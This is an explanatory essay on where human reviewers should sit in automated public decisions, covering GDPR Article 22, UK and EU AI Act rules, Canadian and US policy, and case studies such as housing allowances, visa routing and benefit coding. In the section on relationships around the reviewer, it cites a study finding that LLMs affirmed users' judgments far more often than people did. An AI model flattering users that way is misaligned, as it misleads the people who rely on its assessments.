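Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point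 of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide its own suitable safeguards.

A benefits office will usually need an authorising law, since it has no contract with applicants, and people who need the money for rent are hardly free to refuse consent. Germany's law for social benefits, Section 31a of Book X of its social code, lets an authority fully automate a decision if nothing about the case calls for an official to handle it. The authority must also consider any relevant facts from the applicant that the automated process would miss. In effect, the law requires the authority to have a rule for referring cases to an official, but lets the authority design it.

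Article 22 would be easy to avoid if one organisation could produce a score and another formally make the decision. The Court of Justice of the EU dealt with this in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a loan applicant a poor score, and the lender had refused the loan. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, it gave only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision.

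The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant the loan. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice was concerned that if the lender's decision were the only one, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation under these rules, and the lender wouldn't know enough about the score to give one.

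By the same reasoning, a model's rejection in the housing-allowance office could be the decision even if an employee clicks the button to close the application. The ruling doesn't specify how strongly someone has to rely on a score. Frequent agreement between the score and the outcome can't by itself prove strong reliance, because a very accurate model and a very careful reviewer would also agree nearly every time. The office would need to show what the reviewer considered besides the model's answer.

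### Symbolic involvement at Uber

Having a person in the process may not be enough either. Drivers sued Uber in Amsterdam after it deactivated their accounts over alleged fraud, and Uber replied that its staff had investigated. The district court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in April 2023 because Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. An office in the same position would need evidence of what its reviewers did, not just evidence that it had a review team.

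The Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber over similar practices. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case covers 2018 to 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber's software temporarily deactivated accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. The authority found that these decisions were fully automated and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that a human should have reviewed the decisions first.

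Uber has appealed, so the courts may still change the outcome. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) reports Uber's response that people are now involved in these decisions and that drivers can challenge them. Being able to challenge a decision later doesn't answer Verdier's objection, because drivers lost their Uber income while their accounts were blocked. The authority also included temporary deactivations, which matters for benefits because an office that automatically suspends someone's allowance "pending review" may already have made a significant decision.

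Hennis also argues that the duty stays with the organisation that decides about the person, whoever built the software, and that no contract can transfer meaningful human involvement to a supplier. This is a sound warning for an office that buys a model and runs it on its own files. But under SCHUFA, a company that scores people for its own business can also be making a decision, so more than one organisation may be responsible.

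### The UK's Articles 22A to 22D

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. On 5 February 2026, four new articles replaced Article 22 of that version. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. The new rules don't apply to earlier decisions.

- Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement in taking it.
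- Article 22B restricts such decisions if they rely even partly on special category data, such as information about health.
- Article 22C requires safeguards: the organisation must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it.
- Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement.

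Human involvement before a decision takes effect can keep that decision outside the rules on automated decisions. It differs from human intervention, which a person can request after an automated decision.

The draft guidance from the ICO turns "meaningful" into five conditions. The reviewer should:

1. assess the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome;
2. be able to influence the outcome;
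3. have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
4. have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
5. take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects reviewers to apply these conditions every time they make a decision about a person. It also expects the organisation to keep a record of how the reviewers were involved. In one of its examples, a clocking-in system reports that an employee has been late a certain number of times. An HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning, which counts as meaningful involvement. Involvement isn't meaningful if a person only types in the data and the system makes the decision.

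The ICO also expects organisations to consider how much a decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Profiles are often hard for a reviewer to explain or challenge. Checking for a tenancy agreement involves little or no profiling, so this should be less of a problem.

The rules also cover favourable decisions. The ICO lists both approving and refusing a benefit as decisions with legal effects. If two models answer "yes" and software then calculates and pays the allowance, that is an automated decision. A hospital letter among the scanned documents is special category data, and a decision that relies on it needs either explicit consent or another permitted basis, such as a law that authorises the decision together with a condition of substantial public interest. Giving the models only the pages about the tenancy would reduce the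 risk of relying on such data.

Article 22A's definition includes none of the five conditions, and the final guidance may word them differently. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the previous guidance remains available until the ICO finalises the new version, which will inform a statutory code of practice. On 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. Organisations need the guidance, since the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that they implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

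Under the UK rules, an applicant loses the specific safeguards in Article 22C when an office adds a meaningful human reviewer, because the decision is no longer solely automated. Yet the reviewer may still have relied heavily on the model. The applicant keeps any ordinary right of appeal, but questions about what the reviewer knew about the model have to be addressed under another part of the law.

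### What should an official know about the model?

Public authorities in the UK have a separate duty, known as the Tameside duty, to make reasonable inquiries before they decide. The name comes from a 1976 dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The old council had agreed to replace its grammar schools with comprehensives, but a newly elected council wanted to keep them. Keeping them meant selecting pupils before the next school year, while teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The Secretary of State for education thought the new council's plan unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the old council's plan.

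*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that Lord Diplock, in reviewing that order, asked whether the Secretary of State had asked himself the right question and had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The Secretary of State knew about the teachers' threat but hadn't established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them, so he had not informed himself adequately.

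Huq argues that the same duty covers AI. If a model materially influences a decision, officials should make reasonable inquiries into whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as into the facts of the case. How far they must go depends on the statute they are applying and how much they rely on the system. On this view, a decision might be vulnerable to challenge even if a reviewer read the whole file, because nobody had found out how often the model misreads such files.

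The duty has limits. As Huq explains, in a 2014 dispute about the reburial of King Richard III, the High Court held that it is mainly for the authority to decide what to investigate and how far. The authority doesn't have to make every inquiry that would have been sensible. The court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied that it had the information it needed. In 2019 the Court of Appeal added that having the relevant information matters more when the authority has wider discretion.

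Huq and the legal scholar Paul Craig disagree about whether this standard is strict enough for AI. Craig doubts it, and suggests more searching review where AI puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Huq thinks the existing test can adapt, because when an authority relies heavily on a system, information about the system's reliability becomes central to a rational decision.

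The difference would matter most for an office that had done only a little testing. Suppose it had tried its two models on 50 easy files and found no errors. A judge applying the existing test might well accept that, since the office had at least made some inquiry. Under Craig's approach, the judge could more readily ask why the office had left out difficult scans and had never measured how often both models make the same mistake. An office that had done no testing would struggle to defend itself under either approach, if a court accepts that the duty extends to the system.

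That extension is still an argument, though lawyers who advise local authorities give similar warnings. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* cites Tameside and warns that an authority may struggle to defend a decision if it can't explain where key inputs came from, why they were relevant or how good they were. A sensible office would keep its test results, including the error rate among auto-accepted files, and give reviewers a short summary of the models' common errors. This summary would also help with the ICO's condition about training.

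### What Parliament's rights committee wants

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. The committee says that a person's mere presence in the loop is not enough. According to Crick's summary, someone reviewing an automated outcome should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that the reviewer must also have the permission, power and time to act on that view.

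This kind of independence is a stricter requirement than the ICO's five conditions. A reviewer with full authority and good training could still start from the model's answer, which research suggests would often influence her own. Letting her judge the file before she sees the model's answer would come closer to the committee's standard.

Some scholars doubt that any definition of human oversight can achieve what lawmakers want. Crick cites a 2022 review in which Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Green argued that these policies often assign people tasks that the evidence suggests they can't perform reliably, and that the policies may give false reassurance about flawed systems. His argument is a good reason not to accept human review as a substitute for testing the model, but a weaker reason to remove reviewers, at least where they have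 more information about the case than the model has.

The committee's proposals are not law. The government had two months to respond, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without any commitments.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The GDPR applies its test to individual decisions, whereas Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to the design of a system. Developers of high-risk AI systems must build them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

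- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

A separate article requires the organisation using the system to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

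The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits. The Act makes an exception for systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and pose no significant risk, provided they don't profile people. An office could argue that looking for a tenancy agreement is such a task. That argument would be reasonable if a caseworker used the result to find the right page, but much less convincing if a "no" from the system closed the application.

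Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't generally require anyone to look at each output. A manager who monitors the daily refusals and can stop the software might provide adequate oversight under the Act, even though, under the GDPR, no person took part in any of the decisions. Complying with one law therefore doesn't show that the office has complied with the other.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for its duties on listed high-risk uses, but the EU has postponed them. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, gives December 2027 as the deadline for most global companies. The Act's bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025, and its rules for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies during the postponement.

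Article 14 may influence decisions before organisations have to comply with it. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) draws on it, along with court decisions and research, to explain when human intervention under the GDPR could be meaningful. McClune complains that nobody specifies who the human overseer is or how to do the job. This is partly fair, because the Act lists what the overseer must be able to do but leaves each organisation to choose the person, the workload and the time per case.

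### Rules in the United States and Canada

US federal agencies have no general equivalent of Article 22. Their main rules come from memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. The memorandum covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on someone's rights or safety. A system can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an agency can't avoid the rules by adding a reviewer. The agency must test the system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who operate it and provide suitable human oversight. People affected should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.

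The memorandum covers federal agencies' own use of AI, but states handle many benefit applications. Federal law requires states to have staff employed under merit-system rules certify applicants for food aid. This requirement specifies who must decide, but not how closely that person must review the software's output.

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in force since 2019, covers federal systems that assist an official's judgment as well as those that replace it. The department completes an impact assessment, which puts the system at one of four levels. The system may make decisions without direct human involvement at the lower two levels, but a person has to make the final decision at the upper two. A system for deciding housing allowances might be placed at a lower or upper level, depending on whether the department thinks a wrong refusal would do brief, reversible harm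 or lasting harm.

The Canadian rule is easier to apply than a test of whether involvement was meaningful, because the department knows before it starts whether people must make the final decisions. But requiring a person to decide doesn't guarantee that they will give the case much thought. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published on openparliament.ca, a witness used the term "quasi-automation" for a process in which someone looks at an automated decision for three to five seconds and the organisation then says that a human decided.

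### Three files under these tests

Three files from the housing-allowance office differ in how much a person was involved. The first is the referred file with the landlord's extension letter, which the reviewer examined before entering "yes". The office also referred the second file, because the models disagreed, but the reviewer's screen showed only the better model's "no". She approved the "no" after four seconds, and the office closed the application. Nobody opened the third, the auto-accepted file with the agreement hidden among the bank statements.

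| Rule | Referred and examined | Referred and approved in seconds | Auto-accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Does not apply | Probably applies | Applies, so the office needs an exception |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Article 22C safeguards not required | Safeguards probably required | Safeguards required |
| Tameside duty, on Huq's argument | The office should know how reliable the models are | The same, with more inquiry because it relied on the model more | The same, with the heaviest reliance on the models |
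| EU AI Act, Article 14, if the system is high-risk | Depends on the system | Depends on the system | Depends on the system |
| Canada's directive | Allowed at every level | A person made the final decision, at least formally | Allowed only at the lower two levels |

The first file should pass the ICO's test, provided the reviewer's training covered the models' limitations. The second probably fails, even though she had the authority to enter "yes", because she didn't consider the documents the answer depended on.

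Four seconds is long enough to review some decisions. If a model answers "yes" and cites page 11, a caseworker may need only a few seconds to see a signed, current agreement there. Confirming a "no" means checking that no page contains one, which takes much longer in a folder of badly labelled scans. A single minimum review time would therefore be a poor rule. The office could record which pages the reviewer opened and the reason she gave, and investigate refusals she approved without opening the file.

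Hennis suggests that reviewers should depart from the system's output often enough to prove that they can. Whether this is a fair test depends on how often the model is wrong in a given queue. In the earlier example, the better model was wrong on about a quarter of the referred files, so a reviewer who never overruled it was almost certainly not examining them. If the model is right 99% of the time, a very low rate of changes would prove little.

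The third file fails the test for human involvement even if the office handled the other two well. Article 22 gives the right to each person, and the UK definition concerns involvement in taking "the decision", not in running the service. In that example, 1,008 of the 10,000 files went to a reviewer. Nobody took part in deciding the other 8,992, no matter how carefully she examined hers.

It also doesn't help if her reports lead to better instructions for the models, because the ICO doesn't count designing a system as involvement in its decisions.

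Changing the referral threshold can therefore affect applicants' legal position. When the office in the backlog example let 400 more files through without review, it also made 400 more solely automated decisions. Under UK law, it would have to apply the Article 22C safeguards to each one, so its software needs to record which files a person examined and choose the right letter. If an applicant's agreement was among the bank statements, the office couldn't just write "incomplete". It would also have to give the applicant information about the automated decision and a way to reach a person, and the applicant could then point an official to pages 9 to 12.

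## Where should people sit in an automated public service?

The applicant whose tenancy agreement was among the bank statements could reach an official only after the closure letter had arrived. The housing-allowance office could have involved a person earlier, for example to check the models' answers before the letter went out. It could also have relied on appeals, or on a manager who watches the monthly totals. Each option catches different mistakes, and they all compete for the same staff time.

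| Place | Errors a person there can catch | Errors that person misses |
|---|---|---|
| Setting categories and rules | A missing category, or a rule that is wrong for everyone | A misreading of one file under a good rule |
| Checking every case | Any error that shows in the file | Errors the reviewer overlooks or shares with the model |
| Checking referred cases | Errors that fire a trigger | False agreements and confident mistakes |
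| Confirming every adverse outcome | Wrongful refusals, including false agreements | Wrongful approvals |
| Hearing appeals | Errors that an applicant notices and contests | Errors in the applicant's favour, and refusals that people accept |
| Auditing totals | Patterns, such as refusals concentrated in one group | Individual errors, especially ones that cancel out |

People have the most effect per hour when they set the rules. If someone adds mooring licences to the list of accepted documents, that helps in every later houseboat case. The Department for Transport's reviewers work at this stage when they check the list of themes. But a mistake in a rule affects just as many cases, and a reviewer who applies the rule faithfully will repeat it.

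Having a person confirm every adverse outcome would catch the error in the bank-statement file with the least review work. Suppose 10,000 people apply, and 9,000 of them have supplied a current agreement. Both models miss the agreement in 1% of those 9,000 files, or 90. They correctly answer "no" for 900 of the 1,000 applicants who sent none. The office's software would then close 990 applications, 90 of them wrongly. A rule that sends a case to a person only when the models disagree would catch none of those 90.

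Reviewing all 990 files costs £5,940 at £6 each. If reviewers spot 80% of the 90 wrongful closures, they prevent 72 of them. At £300 per wrongful closure, that saves £21,600. If they also wrongly approve 5% of the other 900 files, at £60 each, those errors cost £2,700. Reviewers would never see a file in which both models wrongly answered "yes", and some of those applicants might later have to repay the money.

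Canada's immigration department (IRCC) uses automated tools that can approve all or part of a routine application but don't refuse applications or recommend refusal, according to its *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*. For one type of application, IRCC also routinely compares the automated results with applications that received a full human review.

The arrangement still leaves some effects on applicants unchecked. An officer who knows that software approves the easy cases may infer something about a case it didn't approve. Delays and requests for more documents can also hurt applicants, though they don't count as refusals. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that applicants often can't tell whether automated sorting affected their case, which makes the sorting hard to challenge.

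Appeals depend on applicants noticing an error and being able to challenge it. In the UK, most people refused a family visit visa lost their full right of appeal under a 2013 Act, though they can still appeal on human rights or race discrimination grounds. According to *Family Visits Inspection* (2015), the Home Office had been processing 40,000 to 50,000 of these appeals a year and expected the change to save £107 million over ten years. The Home Office presumably also lost a large source of information about wrong refusals.

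Data from many cases can reveal problems that a caseworker can't see in a single file. Counsel's *Good decision making* cites the DWP's own fairness analyses of a model that selects benefit claims for investigation, which found statistically significant differences in referrals and outcomes by age, reported illness, nationality and couple status. The differences alone don't establish which referrals were wrong, so someone still has to examine individual cases.

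### A survey code that nobody will check

The Office for National Statistics plans no individual review for Survey Assist. The tool's public record from October 2025 describes it as a prototype being tested for the Transformed Labour Force Survey, an online survey that supports official figures such as the unemployment rate. Respondents describe their job and industry in their own words. If a direct lookup finds no industry code, a search produces candidates, and a Google model (Gemini 1.5 Flash at the time) assesses whether more information would help. Respondents then answer one open and one closed question, and the prototype uses all the answers to choose a code. The team intends to add occupation codes later.

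During testing, the team compares the tool's codes with clerks' codes for thousands of responses, and people judge whether the tool's questions are relevant and suitable. The team planned to try the tool on tens of people in person, then on thousands of volunteers online. Once the tool is in use, no clerk will review its questions or codes. Respondents won't see their codes and will have no way to correct them or appeal against them, although they should be able to skip an AI-written question.

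The Office for National Statistics gives several reasons. Each code fills a field in a dataset used for population statistics, so it has no direct effect on the respondent. The volume is also too large for clerks. The record's figures imply a maximum of about 1.08 million household surveys a year, each covering everyone in the household, though far fewer people will respond and many won't need a follow-up question. The tool also doesn't replace a human check, because this survey already assigns codes automatically after people respond.

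People are therefore involved only at the start and end of the process. Staff design the instructions and the codes. Before publication, analysts check whether the totals are plausible and investigate industries that seem over- or under-represented. The team is also building an evaluation module that will regularly run the tool on a fixed set of responses with known codes. This should show whether accuracy has changed, for instance after Google updates its model.

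This is a reasonable design for population statistics, but coding errors don't always cancel out in the totals. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 workers have jobs in care homes, and the tool wrongly codes 5% of them to other industries and 5% of everyone else to care homes. That removes 100 people and adds 400, so the total is 2,300, which is 15% too high but could easily look plausible to an analyst.

Comparing the tool's codes with known ones would reveal both error rates, so the evaluation module is a better safeguard than an analyst's sense of what looks right. But a fixed test set can detect changes in the tool, not in the economy, so if new kinds of work appear, someone has to code a fresh sample by hand.

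### Would that reasoning carry over to a benefit claim?

Suppose the tool wrongly codes 100 care-home workers to other industries and 100 other people to care homes. The total number of care-home workers is still right, so a statistician can use it even though 200 people have the wrong code. If a benefits office wrongly refuses 100 people and wrongly pays another 100, its refusal rate is also right, but 100 people still go without an allowance they should receive.

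The argument about individual effects therefore doesn't carry over to a different use, even if the software and its accuracy stay the same. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* makes a similar point about software that converts images to text. Using it on an archive may affect nobody, but using it on paper application forms could affect who succeeds if it misreads some styles of handwriting.

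A large caseload may prevent an office from checking every claim, but that doesn't justify checking none. The office could check the refusals or the referred claims, or automate fewer decisions. An office whose caseworkers currently decide every claim also couldn't argue that there was no human check before automation. Survey Assist's regular tests on known answers would transfer well, as would its follow-up questions while the person is still there. A benefits office could also let the applicant confirm how the software has interpreted an answer.

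People who claim Employment and Support Allowance, a DWP benefit for those whose health limits their work, describe their medical conditions in a free-text box. Software matches the text to a list of recognised conditions, much as Survey Assist matches a job to a code. DWP's *Employment and Support Allowance Online Medical Matching* explains that an earlier tool compared spelling and got 35% of conditions right. For example, it matched "chronic fatigue" to "chronic renal failure". In 2024 DWP switched to a small language model that compares meanings, which got 87% right in a test on 360 conditions.

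The software registers the claim using the closest match, and an agent then reviews the case and decides on the benefit. The agent's screen includes a task to check the condition code. The department trains staff to check the result instead of just accepting it, and names "not meaningful" review as a risk. Claimants can appeal the decision in the usual way.

Checking every case makes sense here because an agent can compare a short phrase with a code in seconds. The tool also returns the closest match even when nothing on the list fits well, so it has no "unknown" result that could trigger a referral. However, the DWP doesn't report how many wrong matches agents correct. Its more recent accuracy figure, a monthly average of 91.4%, would still leave about 86 wrong matches per 1,000 for agents to find.

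The department's account of monitoring is also inconsistent. It describes accuracy as "constantly analysed and reviewed", but elsewhere reports that a planned check of live matches is still outstanding because operational staff seem content with the tool. Staff would also be content if they rarely noticed wrong matches, so their contentment doesn't show that the tool is accurate.

### Visit visas and consular enquiries

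UK departments publish transparency records for tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about people. *New records detail how AI helps government make quick, accurate decisions* (2024), a government press release about one batch, states that trained staff remain behind the final decision wherever civil servants use such tools to decide faster. In two of the tools in that batch, people are involved at very different points in the process.

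The Home Office's complexity application routing solution sorts applications for visit visas by likely complexity. It uses fixed rules, and the minister Seema Malhotra told Parliament that it doesn't use AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Visas* (2024). The staff guidance, *Complexity application routing solution (visits) (CARS(V))* (2023), sets out the steps.

1. The software looks for matches with risk profiles, or with details such as phone numbers from earlier fraudulent applications. A match makes the application "complex".
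2. If there is none, it looks for a single strong indicator. A declared criminal record makes the application complex, and relevant past travel can make it "non-complex".
3. If that doesn't settle it, the software checks nine weaker favourable attributes. An application with at least three, including one that staff can verify from official data or other objective evidence, is non-complex. Any other application is complex.

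A person decides every application. Junior caseworkers handle only non-complex ones, and they can issue a visa but not refuse one. If they have doubts, they must pass the application to a more senior colleague. Only more senior staff can therefore refuse a visa, which adds a stronger check on adverse outcomes to the human review every case gets. Staff must also confirm matches with the fraud data, because the software may match only the last nine digits of a phone number.

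The rules still influence how closely a caseworker examines an application. Some profiles include nationality, where a minister has authorised it, and applicants who match them may face extra checks. The Home Office forbids caseworkers from basing their assessment on the complexity rating, but they know which queue an application came from. More scrutiny also tends to find more problems, so a profile can seem accurate partly because of the checks it triggers. To test this, the department would need to give a random sample of non-complex applications the same scrutiny.

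In *An inspection of visit visa operations* (2023), the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI) criticised a lack of first-line checks on how effective the routing was. The Home Office's *Response to the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's report* (2023) welcomed the finding that the routing was generally accurate and pointed to a fortnightly meeting that reviews the tool. People at that meeting can notice an odd pattern in the totals, but they need a sample like the one above to know whether cases that look easy really are.

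The second tool answers British nationals abroad who write to the Foreign Office about problems such as a lost passport. The office receives about 100,000 written enquiries a year, and staff could take several days to reply by hand. Apolitical's *Consular Digital Triage* says that an LLM matches each enquiry to a reply that staff have written and approved in advance. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) adds that the tool works 24 hours a day.

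Here people do the important work before anyone sends an enquiry, by approving the text that the model selects from. The model only selects approved text, so it can't invent a fee or a deadline, but it can still select the wrong text. Someone who asks about a lost passport and receives advice on getting married will notice at once and can ask again, but someone who receives advice for a situation slightly different from their own may follow it. If that happened to 2% of enquirers, it would affect 2,000 people a year, so staff should check a sample of matches as well as the wording of the templates.

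The same ministry puts people at a different point in the process for letters and emails to its ministers. The tool in FCDO's *Correspondence Triage* predicts the type of case and fills in several fields. Staff review every sorted email and can overwrite the tool's entries. This seems sensible, since staff can easily spot a wrong entry that the sender can't see.

### What adjudicators in Colorado did with AI drafts

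None of these records shows whether the people in those places improve the result. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested this with Colorado's labour department. When someone claims unemployment insurance after leaving a job, an adjudicator must establish why they left, and often sends questions to the worker or the employer. The researchers built a tool from two small Llama 3 models, one to suggest topics and the other to draft questions. The adjudicator could edit, delete or add to the questions.

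Eight adjudicators worked through old claims from people who had quit their jobs, using the tool in alternate weeks. They produced 788 responses, most of them sets of questions. Six senior or quality-assurance staff then compared responses to the same claim without knowing who or what had written them.

The tool made no clear difference to quality, and the average time fell by only four seconds. Adjudicators handled simple claims slightly faster, but on complex ones they spent the time they had saved on editing. They also asked slightly more questions with the tool, an average of 4.3 instead of 3.8. Yet all eight adjudicators called it useful, and half believed it saved time.

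Comparing the tool with past practice would have made it look much better. The assessors preferred the model's unedited questions to those the department had originally sent in 54% of comparisons, and the original ones in 31%. There were only 90 comparisons, so this could be chance, although the paper calls the advantage significant. But adjudicators working without AI in the trial also beat the original questions. They may have been unusually good, or taken more care because they had no backlog and knew someone would assess their work.

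The trial's results are encouraging for human review. Adjudicators sent the model's draft unchanged only 22% of the time and almost never discarded it, and the assessors clearly preferred the edited versions to the unedited drafts. Magesh and colleagues found little sign of automation bias. This fits the evidence that people add most when they know the subject better than the model does. But editing a list of questions is a more active task than approving a refusal, and none of these adjudicators had a queue of cases to clear.

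The trial also used old claims, so nobody answered the new questions and no decision depended on them. It can't show whether the tool leads to fewer wrong refusals. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the tool may help weaker adjudicators catch up, but this rests on two people who said it often helped them find new topics. They recommend introducing such tools gradually and continuing to evaluate them, since a test environment can't reproduce the pressures of the real job.

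### Loosening review in stages

Suppose a health service introduces an AI that issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, and loosens human review in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The physician therefore moves from checking every case, which can prevent a bad prescription, to auditing, which can only correct one that a patient may already be using. If the physician finds no errors in the first 100 patients, the likely upper limit on the error rate is 3%, using the shortcut 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of patients checked. After 500 patients without an error, the limit is 0.6%. These figures assume the physician notices every error and that later patients resemble the earlier ones.

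Acne treatment would be a good place to try this, especially if the AI could choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A mistake would usually do limited harm, and a patient who got a rash could stop using the cream. An office that used the same numbers for housing allowance decisions would take a much bigger risk. An error rate of 0.6% across 20,000 decisions would affect 120 people, and some could fall behind on rent before anyone noticed the mistake.

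The office would do better to stage the two answers separately. It could move "yes" answers to later review and then to random samples as evidence builds up, while a person continues to confirm each "no". It should require a measured error rate as well as a number of cases before moving to the next stage, and go back a stage if the model or the rules change.

### Does a reviewer make a flawed system acceptable?

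Ben Green's review of oversight policies, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), implies that agencies can wait too long to consider where people should sit. Green argues that requiring human oversight can legitimise a flawed system, because an agency can answer any concern about errors by pointing to the person who is supposed to catch them. If something goes wrong, that person may take the blame instead of the agency and the supplier.

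Green would make institutions responsible first, by requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to adopt the system.

UK transparency records don't meet this standard. Under the policy in the press release, departments publish them once a tool is live or in a public pilot, which is too late for the public to decide whether to adopt it. The records can still expose a weak justification, as the DWP's conflicting statements about monitoring do. Survey Assist's record appeared before deployment, so early publication is possible.

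Some researchers are more optimistic about oversight. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology, argues that meaningful human oversight is both possible and necessary, according to the Hertie School's *Human-centred control of AI is both possible and necessary* (2026). The evidence from the Colorado adjudicators supports the claim that it is possible, for one task. This doesn't refute Green, who asks for evidence about the particular task a policy gives people. A post on Verfassungsblog (2025) raises a concern similar to his, that human involvement under EU technology law often risks giving the appearance of oversight without the substance.

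Evidence from before a launch can be misleading, which is a harder problem for Green's proposal. In Colorado, satisfied users and a favourable comparison with past work could have justified adopting a tool that brought no average benefit in the trial. Approval should therefore be provisional, and the agency should have to show results from real use by a set date.

The existing system may also be bad. Magesh and colleagues cite a 44% error rate for denials of food aid in the United States, though the official measure counts procedural errors as well as wrong outcomes. If an agency requires evidence only for the new system, it may keep a worse old one. A fair test would run both on the same cases. But automation can also do damage on a scale that individual staff rarely could. A model that Michigan introduced in 2013 to detect unemployment fraud led to false accusations against more than 20,000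 people, some of whom faced fines of up to $100,000.

### The people around the reviewer

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends on relationships between people, whereas most discussions of placement treat the reviewer as working alone. She draws on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who found that expertise in fields such as radiology, policing and law develops through interaction and isn't just something an individual has. She names three relationships that matter: among the professionals who use a system, between them and its developers, and between them and the people their decisions affect.

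Banks expects AI to weaken consultation between colleagues, because a confident score or a well-written answer may make a professional less likely to ask for a second opinion. She cites a study in which leading LLMs affirmed users' judgments 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did so. The study concerned flattering conversation, so it is only indirect evidence about a tool that outputs "yes" or "no". Still, a caseworker who used to ask the person at the next desk about unusual tenancies may well stop if the screen already shows an answer.

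The second relationship is clearly useful in practice. The reviewer in the housing-allowance office learned that extension letters confused the models, and a colleague changed the instructions. Without that contact, the reviewer would have corrected the same error one file at a time. The Home Office encourages visa staff to send feedback on its routing rules. The Colorado researchers chose which task to support after watching adjudicators work.

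The third relationship can supply facts that aren't in the file. An applicant knows that the agreement is on page 9, and a two-minute phone call might settle a question that two models and a reviewer couldn't. An office whose only target is files per hour discourages such calls.

Banks's account explains why the same review step could work in one office and fail in another, but it includes no measure of a good relationship and doesn't help an office decide where to put its next reviewer. Conversation can also spread a mistake. Colleagues who discuss a file before judging it lose the benefit of independent opinions, so they should judge it blind first.

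### Choosing a place

An office can use five criteria to decide where people should review cases: the effect on the person concerned, how easily the office can reverse an error, how easily someone can check the output, the volume of cases, and the ability of the person concerned to contest the outcome. The criteria work best when applied to each possible outcome separately, because a "yes" and a "no" from the same software can need different treatment.

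| Output | Effect of an error | Reversing it | Checking it | Where people are most useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey Assist's industry code | None directly on the respondent | Rarely possible, seldom matters | Easy for one code, impractical for all | Rules, tests on known answers, totals |
| Consular reply | Usually a delay | Easy if the enquirer notices | Often easy for the enquirer | Templates and samples of matches |
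| Medical condition on a benefit claim | Possible confusion over the claim | Easy before the decision | Takes seconds | Every case |
| Housing allowance: "yes" | Possible debt later | Fairly easy if someone finds it soon | Quick if the model cites a page | Referred cases and random samples |
| Housing allowance: "no" | Unpaid rent | Hard once the tenant is in arrears | Requires a search of the whole file | Every adverse outcome, before the letter |

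Whether a person must review a decision before it takes effect should depend mostly on how much it affects someone and how hard that effect is to reverse. Reversibility depends on time as well as on the rules. An office can reverse a refusal on paper after three months, but it can't undo an eviction that happened in the meantime. The law may also require human review where these criteria alone would not.

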